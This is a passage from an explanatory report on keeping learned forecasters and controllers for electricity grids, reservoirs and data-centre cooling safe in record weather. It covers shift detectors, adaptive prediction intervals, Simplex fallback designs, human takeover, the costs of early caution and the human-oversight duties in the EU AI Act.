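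*Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), a study of wind turbines, instead deleted every reading beyond the threshold as an outlier. That makes sense for faulty sensors, but cleaning an archive of electricity demand the same way could remove the record cold snaps that the model most needs. Neither study measured how often the distance would raise false alarms for electricity demand or river flow.

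### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several models and see how far apart their predictions are. If M models predict f₁(x) to f_M(x) and their average is f̄(x), the spread is

s(x) = √( (1/M) Σ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))² )

Disagreement among models trained on the same archive can help detect conditions outside the training range, because the models should agree where data are plentiful and may diverge where there are none. This measure fails when all the models make the same mistake. In a random forest, for example, each tree predicts a constant below its coldest temperature threshold, so the trees disagree no more at −16 °C than just below the lowest of those thresholds.

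Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten LSTMs on 1980–2005 data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. They tested the spread among the networks' forecasts on rivers without dams or diversions in 269 catchments in western Canada. For 2013–2022, they divided the typical size of the forecast errors by the size the spread implied. A ratio of 1 would mean the spread was a fair guide to the error.

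| River flow, compared with the 1980–2005 record | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 5.7 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 10.4 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 14.4 |
| Above the highest flow on record | 17.9 |

The ratio of error to spread was about 2 at ordinary flows. Part of the excess error comes from rainfall and flow measurements, which the spread can't reflect. Sorting days by observed flow also exaggerates the rise in the ratio at high flows, because it selects days when the river rose further than anyone could have predicted. When Gallant and Wilson sorted by predicted flow instead, the ratio still rose from 2.1 to 4.3 in the highest tenth. Since errors grew faster than the spread, multiplying the spread by a constant would not correct it across all flows.

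The ten networks generally disagreed most on the days with the largest forecast errors, so an alarm based on the spread of their forecasts would tend to sound on the right days. But ranking days by predicted flow alone worked nearly as well, so using ten networks added little to the simple rule of being careful when the forecast is high. A dam operator might also mistake the spread for a margin of error and leave far too little room in the reservoir.

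Different kinds of models are more likely to disagree outside the range of their training data. In the earlier ERCOT example, the flat model and the straight-line model agreed at −5 °C but were 18,700 MW apart at −14.2 °C. An operator who ran both would have had a clear warning, but both predictions were too low.

A learned controller can supply a similar signal. Jang and colleagues used a measure of uncertainty to choose training weather. The same measure could also trigger an alarm, but they did not test whether it would have warned a building's owner in time.

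### Running checks on forecast errors

An operator can also watch the errors themselves. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers usually call it the Page–Hinkley test. If eₜ is the latest error in standard deviations, the version that looks for forecasts that are too low is

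Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

The allowance k keeps ordinary scatter from accumulating. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, a forecast that starts running two standard deviations too low adds 1.5 to the sum each day and triggers the alarm on the fourth day. A bias of one standard deviation takes about 11 days to trigger it. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once every two and a half years.

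A single error of six standard deviations would raise the alarm on the first day, but by then a grid operator would already have scheduled too few plants. The check can therefore help only on the remaining days of a long cold spell.

A controller's actions are hard to check directly, because nobody records what the right action would have been. Engineers can instead compare the predictions of the controller's model with what happened. If the model predicted that a building would reach 20 °C by 8 am and it only reached 17 °C, either the weather, the equipment or the model is outside the usual range.

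Errors in load forecasts are not independent, because a forecast that is too low today is more likely to be too low tomorrow. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, designed a detector that allows for this. It first predicts each day's average error from earlier errors and keeps only the unexpected part. For every recent day k on which load might have shifted, it then calculates

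log Λ(k) = −½ log(1 + σ²Q) + σ²Z² / (2(1 + σ²Q))

Z adds up the unexpected errors since day k, Q measures how much information those days provide about a shift, and σ is the typical size of shift the designer expects. The alarm sounds when log Λ(k) reaches log A for any k. Nikseresht proves that false alarms then occur at least A days apart on average, provided the errors' normal behaviour is known.

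A detector that treats persistent errors as independent can raise false alarms too soon. In simulations with A set to 200 days and strongly persistent errors, such a detector raised a false alarm after 75 days on average, while the new detector's average was never below 1,813 days. However, the new detector can be slow to detect a real shift. With A set to five years, it takes about 16 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation if the errors are independent, but 350 days if they are strongly persistent. For a shift twice as large, the delays are 4 and 14 days.

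Nikseresht ran the detector on New England data for 2008–2016 and PJM data for 2019–2021. These are some of its alarms:

| Event | Grid | Estimated change in load | Days from start of shift to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice storm, December 2008 | New England | −1,050 MW | 2 |
| Tropical Storm Irene, August 2011 | New England | −1,100 MW | 2 |
| Snowstorm, October 2011 | New England | −1,130 MW | 2 |
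| Blizzard, January 2015 | New England | −670 MW | 2 |
| Covid restrictions, spring 2020 | PJM | −3,890 MW | 27 |
| Reopening, June 2020 | PJM | +4,420 MW | 20 |

The shortest possible delay is two days, because the detector needs three days of data. In New England, it raised 11 alarms in nine years, eight of which matched one of these storms or the recovery from it. In PJM, it raised five in three years, and only the two pandemic alarms matched a known event. If the unmatched alarms were all false, the detector raised one false alarm every three years in New England and one a year in PJM, though some may reflect real changes that nobody documented.

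Missed events are harder to count because Nikseresht lists alarms rather than all the events that should have caused one. The list has no alarm for Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to many customers in New England in October 2012. The detector also skips any day within a day of a public holiday, so during Winter Storm Elliott it would have skipped 24 December, when PJM's plant outages peaked.

The storm alarms don't show that the detector can identify when a load model is failing. Load fell because storms had cut off customers or halted business, and the forecasts used observed temperatures, so there were no weather-forecast errors to detect. Removing the detector also barely changed the average forecast error, because the forecasting model already corrects itself using the past two weeks of errors. Nikseresht sees the alarms as useful for showing operators when demand shifted and by how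 much.

Such checks can miss slow changes altogether. ADWIN, a widely used detector, compares the average error in the older and newer parts of a window of recent data. In *When to Retrain* (2026), a general study of machine-learning systems, it never triggered retraining in 27 test settings where change was gradual and the model updated itself continuously. The updates kept the errors nearly steady, so the two averages never differed enough for ADWIN to detect a change. If a load model were retrained every day, the detector could miss the gradual spread of heat pumps in the same way, until a cold snap exposed it.

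### Prediction intervals that adapt

Many forecasters give both a single figure and an interval that should contain the actual load, for example, 90% of the time. One method, conformal prediction, sets the interval's width from past errors. If 90% of recent forecasts were within 2,000 MW of the actual load, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 2,000 MW. This again assumes stationarity, because it works if future errors resemble past ones.

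Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the width respond to misses. Let α be the target share of misses and αₜ the setting in use at time t. The interval uses the error size that a share 1 − αₜ of past forecasts stayed within. After each outcome, the setting changes to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take it from 0.10 to 0.055, 0.01 and then −0.035. Below zero, no past error is large enough, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. It stays that way for seven forecasts, each of which counts as a hit because an infinite interval can't miss.

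An infinite interval gives an operator no idea how much reserve to hold, though the operator could treat a very low setting as an alarm. A smaller step avoids such jumps but reacts more slowly. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. With that step, the setting would fall below zero only after 23 misses in a row.

They proved that over T forecasts the share of misses differs from the target by at most

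(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting setting, and this holds however the data change. For a year of hourly forecasts with a step of 0.005, the limit is about 2 percentage points. For the 72 hours of a storm it exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The misses can all fall in the storm as long as the rest of the year makes up for them. Day-ahead forecasts add a delay, because the operator issues 24 hourly intervals before learning whether the first was right.

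The infinite intervals occur in practice. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) tested the original method on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales. The method's intervals covered 90–91% of outcomes, close to the target, but their average width was infinite for all three forecasting models. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six newer methods on part of the same data, and one of them also had an infinite average width. The longest run of misses ranged from one to seven half-hours across the methods, and the three methods with the shortest runs generally had wider intervals. On demand data from Ordos in China, *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) achieved narrower intervals than an earlier adaptive method while keeping coverage near 90%. None of these papers reports results for extreme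 weather separately from ordinary days.

*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* reports results for heat waves and cold snaps separately. The model's prediction intervals widen when its internal estimates vary, but they don't adapt online. With a 90% target, they covered 89.6% of outcomes in heat waves and 90.1% in cold snaps, while an ordinary LSTM's covered only 65% and 67%. Some passages are garbled, which is a reason for caution about the paper's numbers. The extreme periods it tests are also far too common to show that coverage would be as good in a record freeze.

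Even a sound method rarely covers exactly 90% of outcomes in a given year, and it's hard to tell when a departure signals a problem. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) examines this for New England, using one year of hourly data to set the width of the prediction intervals and the next to test it. If the hours were independent, the standard error of the coverage would be about 0.45 percentage points, and 88% would look like a clear failure. Because errors persist from one hour to the next, the study resamples blocks of 424 hours, about 18 days, to estimate how far coverage can stray by chance.

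### Concept shift and warning time

A detector that uses only inputs can't detect concept shift, because the distribution of inputs stays the same. Any quantity calculated from the inputs alone behaves as it did before, so the chance of an alarm after the shift equals the false-alarm rate, whatever the threshold. This holds for the Mahalanobis distance and for the spread of an ensemble, since both depend only on the inputs.

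During Fern, the temperature at ERCOT's peak was well within the range of an archive that includes the 2021 freeze. A distance measure based on temperature, hour and weekday would therefore have raised no alarm, even though cutbacks by large customers left the forecast far too high. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that input monitoring relies on the assumption that a change in the inputs signals a loss of accuracy. People still use it when the true outcome takes too long to arrive. That is the case for a planner projecting river flow for 2050, but a grid operator learns the actual load within the hour and can check errors directly.

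Input detectors have a large advantage for weather because operators can run them on a forecast. ERCOT's meteorologist warned of severe cold 12 days before the February 2021 blackouts, and California's operators knew a week ahead that demand would probably set a record in September 2022. An operator could calculate D² for each member of a weather ensemble. If 10 of 50 members exceed the threshold for Thursday, there is roughly a 20% chance that Thursday's weather will be outside the model's training range, and operators still have time to start plants or fill tanks.

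An alarm that uses a weather forecast to detect conditions outside the training range can fail when the forecast is wrong. Many of the heat records of 2022 were hotter than any member of ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble predicted, so an alarm based on that ensemble could miss a record. PJM's forecasts during Fern overstated the cold and could have set off a false alarm.

Unlike changes in the weather, few other shifts are forecast. A data centre can switch to its own generators, a cryptocurrency mine can shut down or a sensor can freeze up without notice. Operators can anticipate some changes from the dates of public holidays or a large customer's application to connect to the grid, but they have to collect that information separately. Weather forecasts also don't cover the controller's own effects, such as letting a reservoir rise to a level not seen before at that time of year, so a detector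 also needs the state of the system as an input.

### Setting thresholds with few examples

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a detector of rare events produces mostly false alarms. Suppose conditions leave a model's training range on one day in five years, and a detector always catches such a day but also flags 1% of ordinary days. Over five years, it raises one true alarm and about 18 false ones. Operators who have checked 18 false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously. If the detector ran hourly with the same 1% false alarm rate, it would raise about 88 false alarms a year.

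Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *AIFL* (2026) illustrates this tradeoff for floods, although its model forecasts river flow worldwide rather than detecting shifts. The model raises few false alarms but identifies only about half of frequent floods and a third of 50-year floods.

*Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (2026) measured how often checks for meter faults in 12 buildings missed faults or raised false alarms. The researchers looked for meters stuck on one value and set each meter's threshold from its normal behaviour. Three meters naturally showed constant readings for long periods, so their thresholds rose to between 62 and 1,371 hours. The researchers inserted artificial faults lasting eight hours. The checks missed one of four in one test and two of four in another, while discarding 4–7% of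 the training data, mostly because of natural anomalies that the study counted as false alarms. The study tested sensor faults rather than extreme weather, but the same problem can occur with weather, because a threshold loose enough to accept every unusual day in the archive may also accept a future disaster.

Engineers can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate well because ordinary days are plentiful, but extreme events are too rare to estimate its miss rate well. If a detector caught all three extreme events in an archive, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than 10%, it would have to catch 29 events in a row. For a 1-in-20-year freeze at one location, that would take about 580 years.

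Developers can partly test a detector by removing the most extreme days from the archive, fitting both the model and the detector to the rest, and checking whether the detector flags the removed days on which the model does badly. Data from other regions or simulated storms provide more test cases if they resemble real conditions. Operators can also set the detector's threshold according to how many false alarms a year they will tolerate, but the miss rate will remain unknown.

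In principle, the costs determine the threshold. If responding to an alarm costs a and an undetected event costs b, an operator should respond whenever the probability of the event exceeds a/b. If extra reserves for a day cost $2 million and would prevent a blackout costing $400 million, the operator should buy them when the probability of the blackout exceeds 0.5%. An archive with few or no examples of an event can't provide an estimate of a probability that small, so the precise threshold remains a matter of judgement.

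Climate change also shifts the false-alarm rate. If an engineer sets a temperature limit that 1% of days exceed, and the average then rises by half a standard deviation, about 3.4% of days will exceed the limit. Updating the limit every year stops the extra alarms, but it also makes the detector treat a slow change as normal, whether or not the model has been adapted to it.

The right threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm that makes a duty officer recheck a forecast wastes a few minutes, while one that takes a controller out of service may do much more harm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers judge detectors by their delay and false-alarm rate, not by how useful the resulting response is.

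## Handing control to a fallback or a person

An alarm is useful only if something else can run the system more safely and take over in time. Control engineers have a standard design for this, which they developed for software too complex to verify and now apply to learned controllers.

### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the design, called Simplex, in the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can prove safe, with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified. At each step:

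1. The complex controller, which may be a learned one, proposes an action.
2. A monitor estimates the state the system would be in after that action.
3. If the fallback could still bring the system to safety from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the monitor rejects the action and the fallback takes over.

The monitor doesn't need to know whether an action is the best one or how the controller chose it. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary one uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*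 (2026) points out that the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety. It may waste energy or water while doing so.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches a physical limit. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, compares switching at the limit to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Engineers therefore calculate a smaller recovery region. If x is the system's deviation from its target, they look for a matrix P such that the quantity

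V(x) = xᵀPx

keeps falling for as long as the fallback is in charge. All the states with V(x) below some value c form an ellipsoid, and under the fallback the system can't leave it. Engineers choose the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the physical limits, and the monitor switches at its edge. Where no precise model of the plant exists, as in many chemical processes, they may have to find the region by experiment.

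Sha also argued numerically for keeping the fallback simple. Suppose the chance that a program runs for some period without failing is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent developing it. With C = 1 and E = 10, the program fails about 10% of the time. If the team splits the same effort among three versions and takes a majority vote, the system fails about 17% of the time, because each version is much less reliable. If the team instead puts half the effort into the complex controller and half into a fallback a tenth as complex, both fail at once only about 0.4% of the time.

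This last figure assumes that the monitor is perfect and that the two controllers fail independently. Foo notes that these assumptions are hard to meet in practice, and record weather makes independence even less likely because it affects both controllers at the same time. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to teams of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence of using different designs helps against bugs, but two designs based on the same weather records can still both fail in conditions those records don't cover.

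### A switch that comes too late

A reservoir shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a storm brings in 2,000 m³ of water a second, while a learned controller that has never met such a storm releases only 500. At noon the reservoir has 27 million m³ of empty space. The fallback can match the inflow, but it may raise the release by only 250 m³ a second each hour, to avoid sending a sudden wave downstream. It therefore needs six hours, and in that time the reservoir takes in another

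½ × 1,500 m³/s × 6 hours = 16.2 million m³

Until the switch, the reservoir loses 5.4 million m³ of space every hour.

| Time of switch | Space left | Space the fallback needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 27.0 million m³ | 16.2 million m³ | 10.8 million m³ to spare |
| 2 pm | 16.2 million m³ | 16.2 million m³ | The reservoir just holds |
| 4 pm | 5.4 million m³ | 16.2 million m³ | The reservoir overflows shortly after 5 pm |

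A monitor that waits until 80% of the space has gone would switch at 4 pm, two hours after the last safe moment. If a duty officer needs an hour to understand the situation and approve the switch, the monitor has to raise the alarm by 1 pm, when only a fifth of the space has gone. On most days such an early alarm would be unnecessary. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes the general conflict between never letting the system become unsafe and leaving the complex controller in charge as much as possible.

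Suppose the inflow is 2,500 m³ a second. Even if the gates can eventually release that much, the fallback needs eight hours and 28.8 million m³ of space, so noon is already too late to hand over control. A 25% increase in inflow raises the space needed by 78%, because that space grows with the square of the gap between inflow and release. A fallback that engineers verified for the largest flood on record can therefore fail in a moderately larger one.

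### Filters that correct single actions

Some designs leave the learned controller in control and only correct its unsafe actions. A safety filter takes the controller's proposed action, u₀, and chooses the action u that minimises (u − u₀)² among those that keep the system in the safe region. In the reservoir example, a filter would do nothing until 2 pm, then raise the release just enough to keep the situation recoverable. It would let the learned controller choose the release again as soon as there was some safety margin.

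In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compare the drawbacks of filters and Simplex. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem while the system runs, and it can cause chattering, which is rapid jumping back and forth in the action. That would wear out a valve or a gate motor. Simplex avoids this, but the complex controller can operate only within the fallback's certified region, so a cautious estimate of that region leads to frequent handovers.

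AEMO's reserve rule in Australia, described earlier, works like a filter around a forecaster, because the model can raise the reserve but can't push it below the N-2 level. Like filters in general, it leaves the model to make every choice it doesn't forbid, even outside the model's training range. A safety filter might let a building fall to 6 °C, for example, because the pipes wouldn't freeze, though the building would be too cold to work in. Simplex's monitor checks the physical state, so it reacts only once the system has moved towards its safety limit. To act earlier, an operator can add one of the detectors from the previous section and hand over control based on a forecast, days before the system's state changes.

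### The fallback's own range

All these designs depend on a working fallback, but engineers verified it only for conditions they had seen or could imagine. Sha requires the simple controller to function correctly for all faults "under the fault model", which leaves out any fault the engineers did not include. At Guy's Hospital in 2022, the simple, well-understood part of the system was the cooling plant, which had come through two earlier heat waves. At Wivenhoe, the manual's strategies contradicted each other, and nobody noticed until the first large flood.

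Heat and ice can also change the equipment during the event. A recovery region calculated for five working pumps is too large if two of them have tripped, so the monitor will switch too late. Jäger and colleagues address part of this problem by calculating the region from current conditions while the system runs, and by choosing among several fallbacks. In their tests on mobile robots, the design kept the robot safe after they injected faults, and it shielded a controller trained by imitation. For a reservoir, the equivalent would be recalculating the required empty space whenever the inflow forecast or the number of working gates changes.

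Mehmood et al. (2021) drop the requirement that engineers prove in advance that the fallback is safe everywhere. In their Black-Box Simplex, the fallback proposes a sequence of commands to follow the complex controller's next action. The monitor predicts what the system would do under this plan and stores the plan if it is safe. If a later plan fails this check, the system carries out the stored one. However, if the prediction uses an inflow forecast that is too low, the monitor can approve a plan that ends in a flood.

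A very simple fallback has two advantages in unfamiliar weather. A rule such as "open the gates as fast as the downstream limit allows" does not rely on a fitted relation between rain and runoff, which could be wrong. It also has so few parts that engineers can test it in a few minutes on floods two or three times larger than the record.

### Cooling controllers in service

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known case of a learned controller with this kind of protection. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effect of different combinations of actions on temperature and energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions. It checks the best remaining action against limits set by the site's operators and sends it to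 the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits.

If the controller breaks a constraint, the plant automatically moves smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI control at any time and return to the site's fixed rules. Google kept the controller within a narrower range of settings than the plant allows and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. The savings still grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months, while the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

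The design therefore combines a filter with a fallback and a human override. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the plant fell back to its rules or how the controller behaved on an exceptionally hot day. One of Google's operators praised the controller for learning to use cold winter weather to make colder water, which shows that it adapts to weather within the range of its training data. This kind of confidence check has the weakness described in the previous section, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction in conditions missing from that data.

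More recent descriptions suggest that Google still uses learned models for cooling. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes models that develop control strategies through reinforcement learning and keep adapting to changing conditions and workloads. Greentech Lead reports cooling energy savings of around 30%, the same as in 2018.

Meta also uses reinforcement learning for cooling. It has used AI since 2021 to set the flow of air into its data centres, according to *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). In one pilot region, reinforcement learning cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%. Meta was still using it to help optimise cooling in August 2026, according to *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026). The controller trains in a physics-based simulator, which Meta (2022) checked against a sharp drop in outdoor temperature and 24 random dates in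 2021. On the random dates, the simulated supply air temperature was off by 0.7 °C on average. These checks are useful evidence about the simulator in the cold, but they did not test the controller or cover record heat.

Learned cooling controllers have spread beyond these two companies. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) describes one that was trained on limited operating records and then ran the air cooling in a large working data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports growing use across the industry but warns that the advertised savings are hard to compare. Savings also average over a year of mostly ordinary weather, so they are the wrong measure of how a controller performs in a heat wave.

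### ERCOT changes forecasters before a storm

The best-documented handover on a power grid involved two forecasters and no learned controller. On 6 December 2022, ERCOT upgraded its main load-forecasting system, supplied by Itron. The upgrade was meant to help in the kind of weather that followed. According to S&P Global, it included better forecasting of extreme weather and let staff choose among all available weather models. But it also made the system count the effect of holidays twice. People generally use less electricity on holidays, so the forecasts for late December were too low.

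ERCOT's staff noticed the problem in the days before Winter Storm Elliott and switched to their backup, a General Electric system whose models used forecasts from a single weather provider. On 21 December, ERCOT forecast a peak of 67,775 MW for the next day. Demand reached 73,658 MW, so the forecast was too low by 5,883 MW, or 8% of actual demand. The following day's forecast was 4% too low. By contrast, ERCOT's day-ahead forecasts are usually too high, which the operator describes as deliberately conservative.

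People detected the fault before it could do harm, but the fallback was disappointing. Calvin Opheim, a forecaster at ERCOT, told a working group that the backup had "higher forecast errors than if the Itron models had been operational". Of the vendors, Itron said that its software was not at fault and that ERCOT had not had time to test the new features thoroughly. General Electric said it was confident in its software in extreme weather and was helping ERCOT to configure it properly.

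The backup was only partly to blame. Dan Woodfin, who runs system operations at ERCOT, said the cold came "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had forecast, and a better load model would have received the same weather forecasts. No one knows how the faulty version of the main system would have performed, but it might have been worse than the backup because it was subtracting the holidays twice.

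An operator could avoid much of this. Upgrades belong in spring or autumn, so that staff aren't still learning how new software handles Christmas sixteen days before a severe storm. The previous version is a natural fallback if the operator keeps it working. Running a backup alongside the main system every day produces a record of the backup's errors, so staff know in advance how it behaves in a freeze and whether its weather input is a weak point.

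### People as the fallback

For many systems the final fallback is a person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to monitor the machine and step in when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an expert who only watches gradually loses their expertise. People also struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An operator called in by an alarm has to work out under pressure what the plant has been doing for the past hour and what it is likely to do next, which someone running it by hand would already know.

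Emergencies make this worse because the machine hands over control when conditions are unusual and the operator needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. For example, a learned cooling controller that runs its fans harder as a condenser clogs would keep the room at its target temperature until shortly before the cooling failed.

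Experiments in other fields support much of this. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance in routine operation but harmed it when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a system went from analysing information to selecting actions, which is roughly the difference between a learned forecaster and a learned controller. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble tracking their position and working out what to do next. The decline seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while it was automated.

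Research on grid control rooms has begun to treat the operator's attention as a limited resource. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition on the Grid2Op simulator in which a learned controller had to warn the operator in advance when its confidence in its own actions was low. Each warning used part of an attention budget, so a controller that sent warnings constantly soon could not send any more. The competition tested whether controllers sent warnings at the right time, but it could not test whether a real person could have used them, because the simulation represented the operator only as a number.

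ERCOT has suggested that language models could one day guide its operators in near real time during crises such as extreme weather. It also lists missing safety guardrails and a shortage of specialised training data among the models' limits. A model's training would cover such crises least well, and operators would have less time than usual to check its advice.

Bainbridge recommended that operators practise, either by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Grid operators already rehearse restarting a grid after a total blackout, though few of them will ever have to do it. Even a simple drill can help. Staff at St Thomas' planned to hose down the condensers in July 2022 but had trouble connecting the hose, a problem that a rehearsal in June would probably have revealed. Bainbridge also recognised that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen,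 and this limit applies to learned controllers too.

Handing over early and in stages reduces the problem further, and this suits weather unusually well because forecasts give days of notice. An operator could, for example, tighten the learned controller's limits when an ensemble forecast first shows a chance of record heat, require a person to approve each action starting the day before, and switch to fixed rules on the morning of the event. Staff would then be familiar with the situation before the hardest hours. The drawback is a few days of less efficient operation, often for a heat wave that does not come.

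A person can take over only where there is time, as with a reservoir, a building or a day-ahead plant schedule. When the frequency of the Texas grid fell in February 2021, operators had minutes to order load shedding. Relays act within a fraction of a second, so a learned controller working at that speed needs an automatic fallback.

### The cost of switching early

Caution costs money, and the people who pay for it may object. Mon Power, a utility, challenged PJM's early scheduling of gas plants for Winter Storm Fern. It wants to recover $145 million in storm costs and argues that PJM may have broken its own rules. Howland reported that PJM asked FERC on 26 October 2026 to dismiss the complaint as a "fishing expedition".

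PJM had faced the opposite complaint after Elliott. Nautilus Power, a power plant owner, asked FERC to cancel its penalties for failing to run, arguing that PJM had given it too little notice to buy gas (RTO Insider's *IPP Asks FERC to Dismiss PJM Performance Penalties over Elliott Outages*). The plants that failed to run faced about $1.8 billion in penalties in total, according to Utility Dive, and PJM urged FERC to reject all the complaints.

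PJM made $805 million in extra payments to plants during Fern, including $247 million to 51 generating units in the Chicago area. Romero Luna attributes the expense to loose requirements for power plants rather than to PJM's caution. A plant can currently earn payments for being available even if it takes 48 hours to start or can't start below −12 °C. PJM could accept that it must schedule such plants early and write down how it decides. Alternatively, it could require them either to start within the day-ahead timetable or to be running whenever it issues an alert.

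PJM and Romero Luna's office are working to define and document how PJM schedules plants ahead of the day-ahead market. PJM and some market participants also want energy prices to reflect such cautious decisions. By Romero Luna's rough estimate, raising prices by $200 per megawatt-hour during Fern would have cut the extra payments by about $300 million but added $5.9 billion to the cost of energy.

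Whether the caution was worth $805 million depends on what it prevented. Suppose an outage like the one in Texas cuts off 20,000 MW for three days, and each undelivered megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000. The damage is then $14.4 billion, so the payments are worthwhile if they lower the chance of such an outage by at least 5.6 percentage points. The real threshold is lower, because PJM would have made some of the payments anyway. Nobody can measure a change of a few percentage points in the chance of an outage that did not happen, which is why such disputes end up before a regulator.

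If an operator takes a learned controller out of service because of an alarm and the heat wave then misses, the only visible result is the extra cost. A written rule that sets the threshold in advance and includes the reasoning behind it is easier to defend than a decision made at the time.

### Legal duties of human oversight

Some laws already require a person in the control room. In North America, NERC's standards require grid operators to run their real-time desks with certified staff. The standards predate learned controllers and do not specify how much control those staff may hand to one.

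The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management or operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires robustness and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it, so a Simplex design would help a developer comply.

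The Act is less clear about which systems these duties cover. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A day-ahead load forecaster probably doesn't fit that description. A learned controller that opens a dam's gates protects people directly, but its owner might argue that it isn't a safety component because the dam can't function without it.

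These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A controller that a utility installs before then could remain exempt for years, and routine retraining on newer weather data may not count as a change of design.
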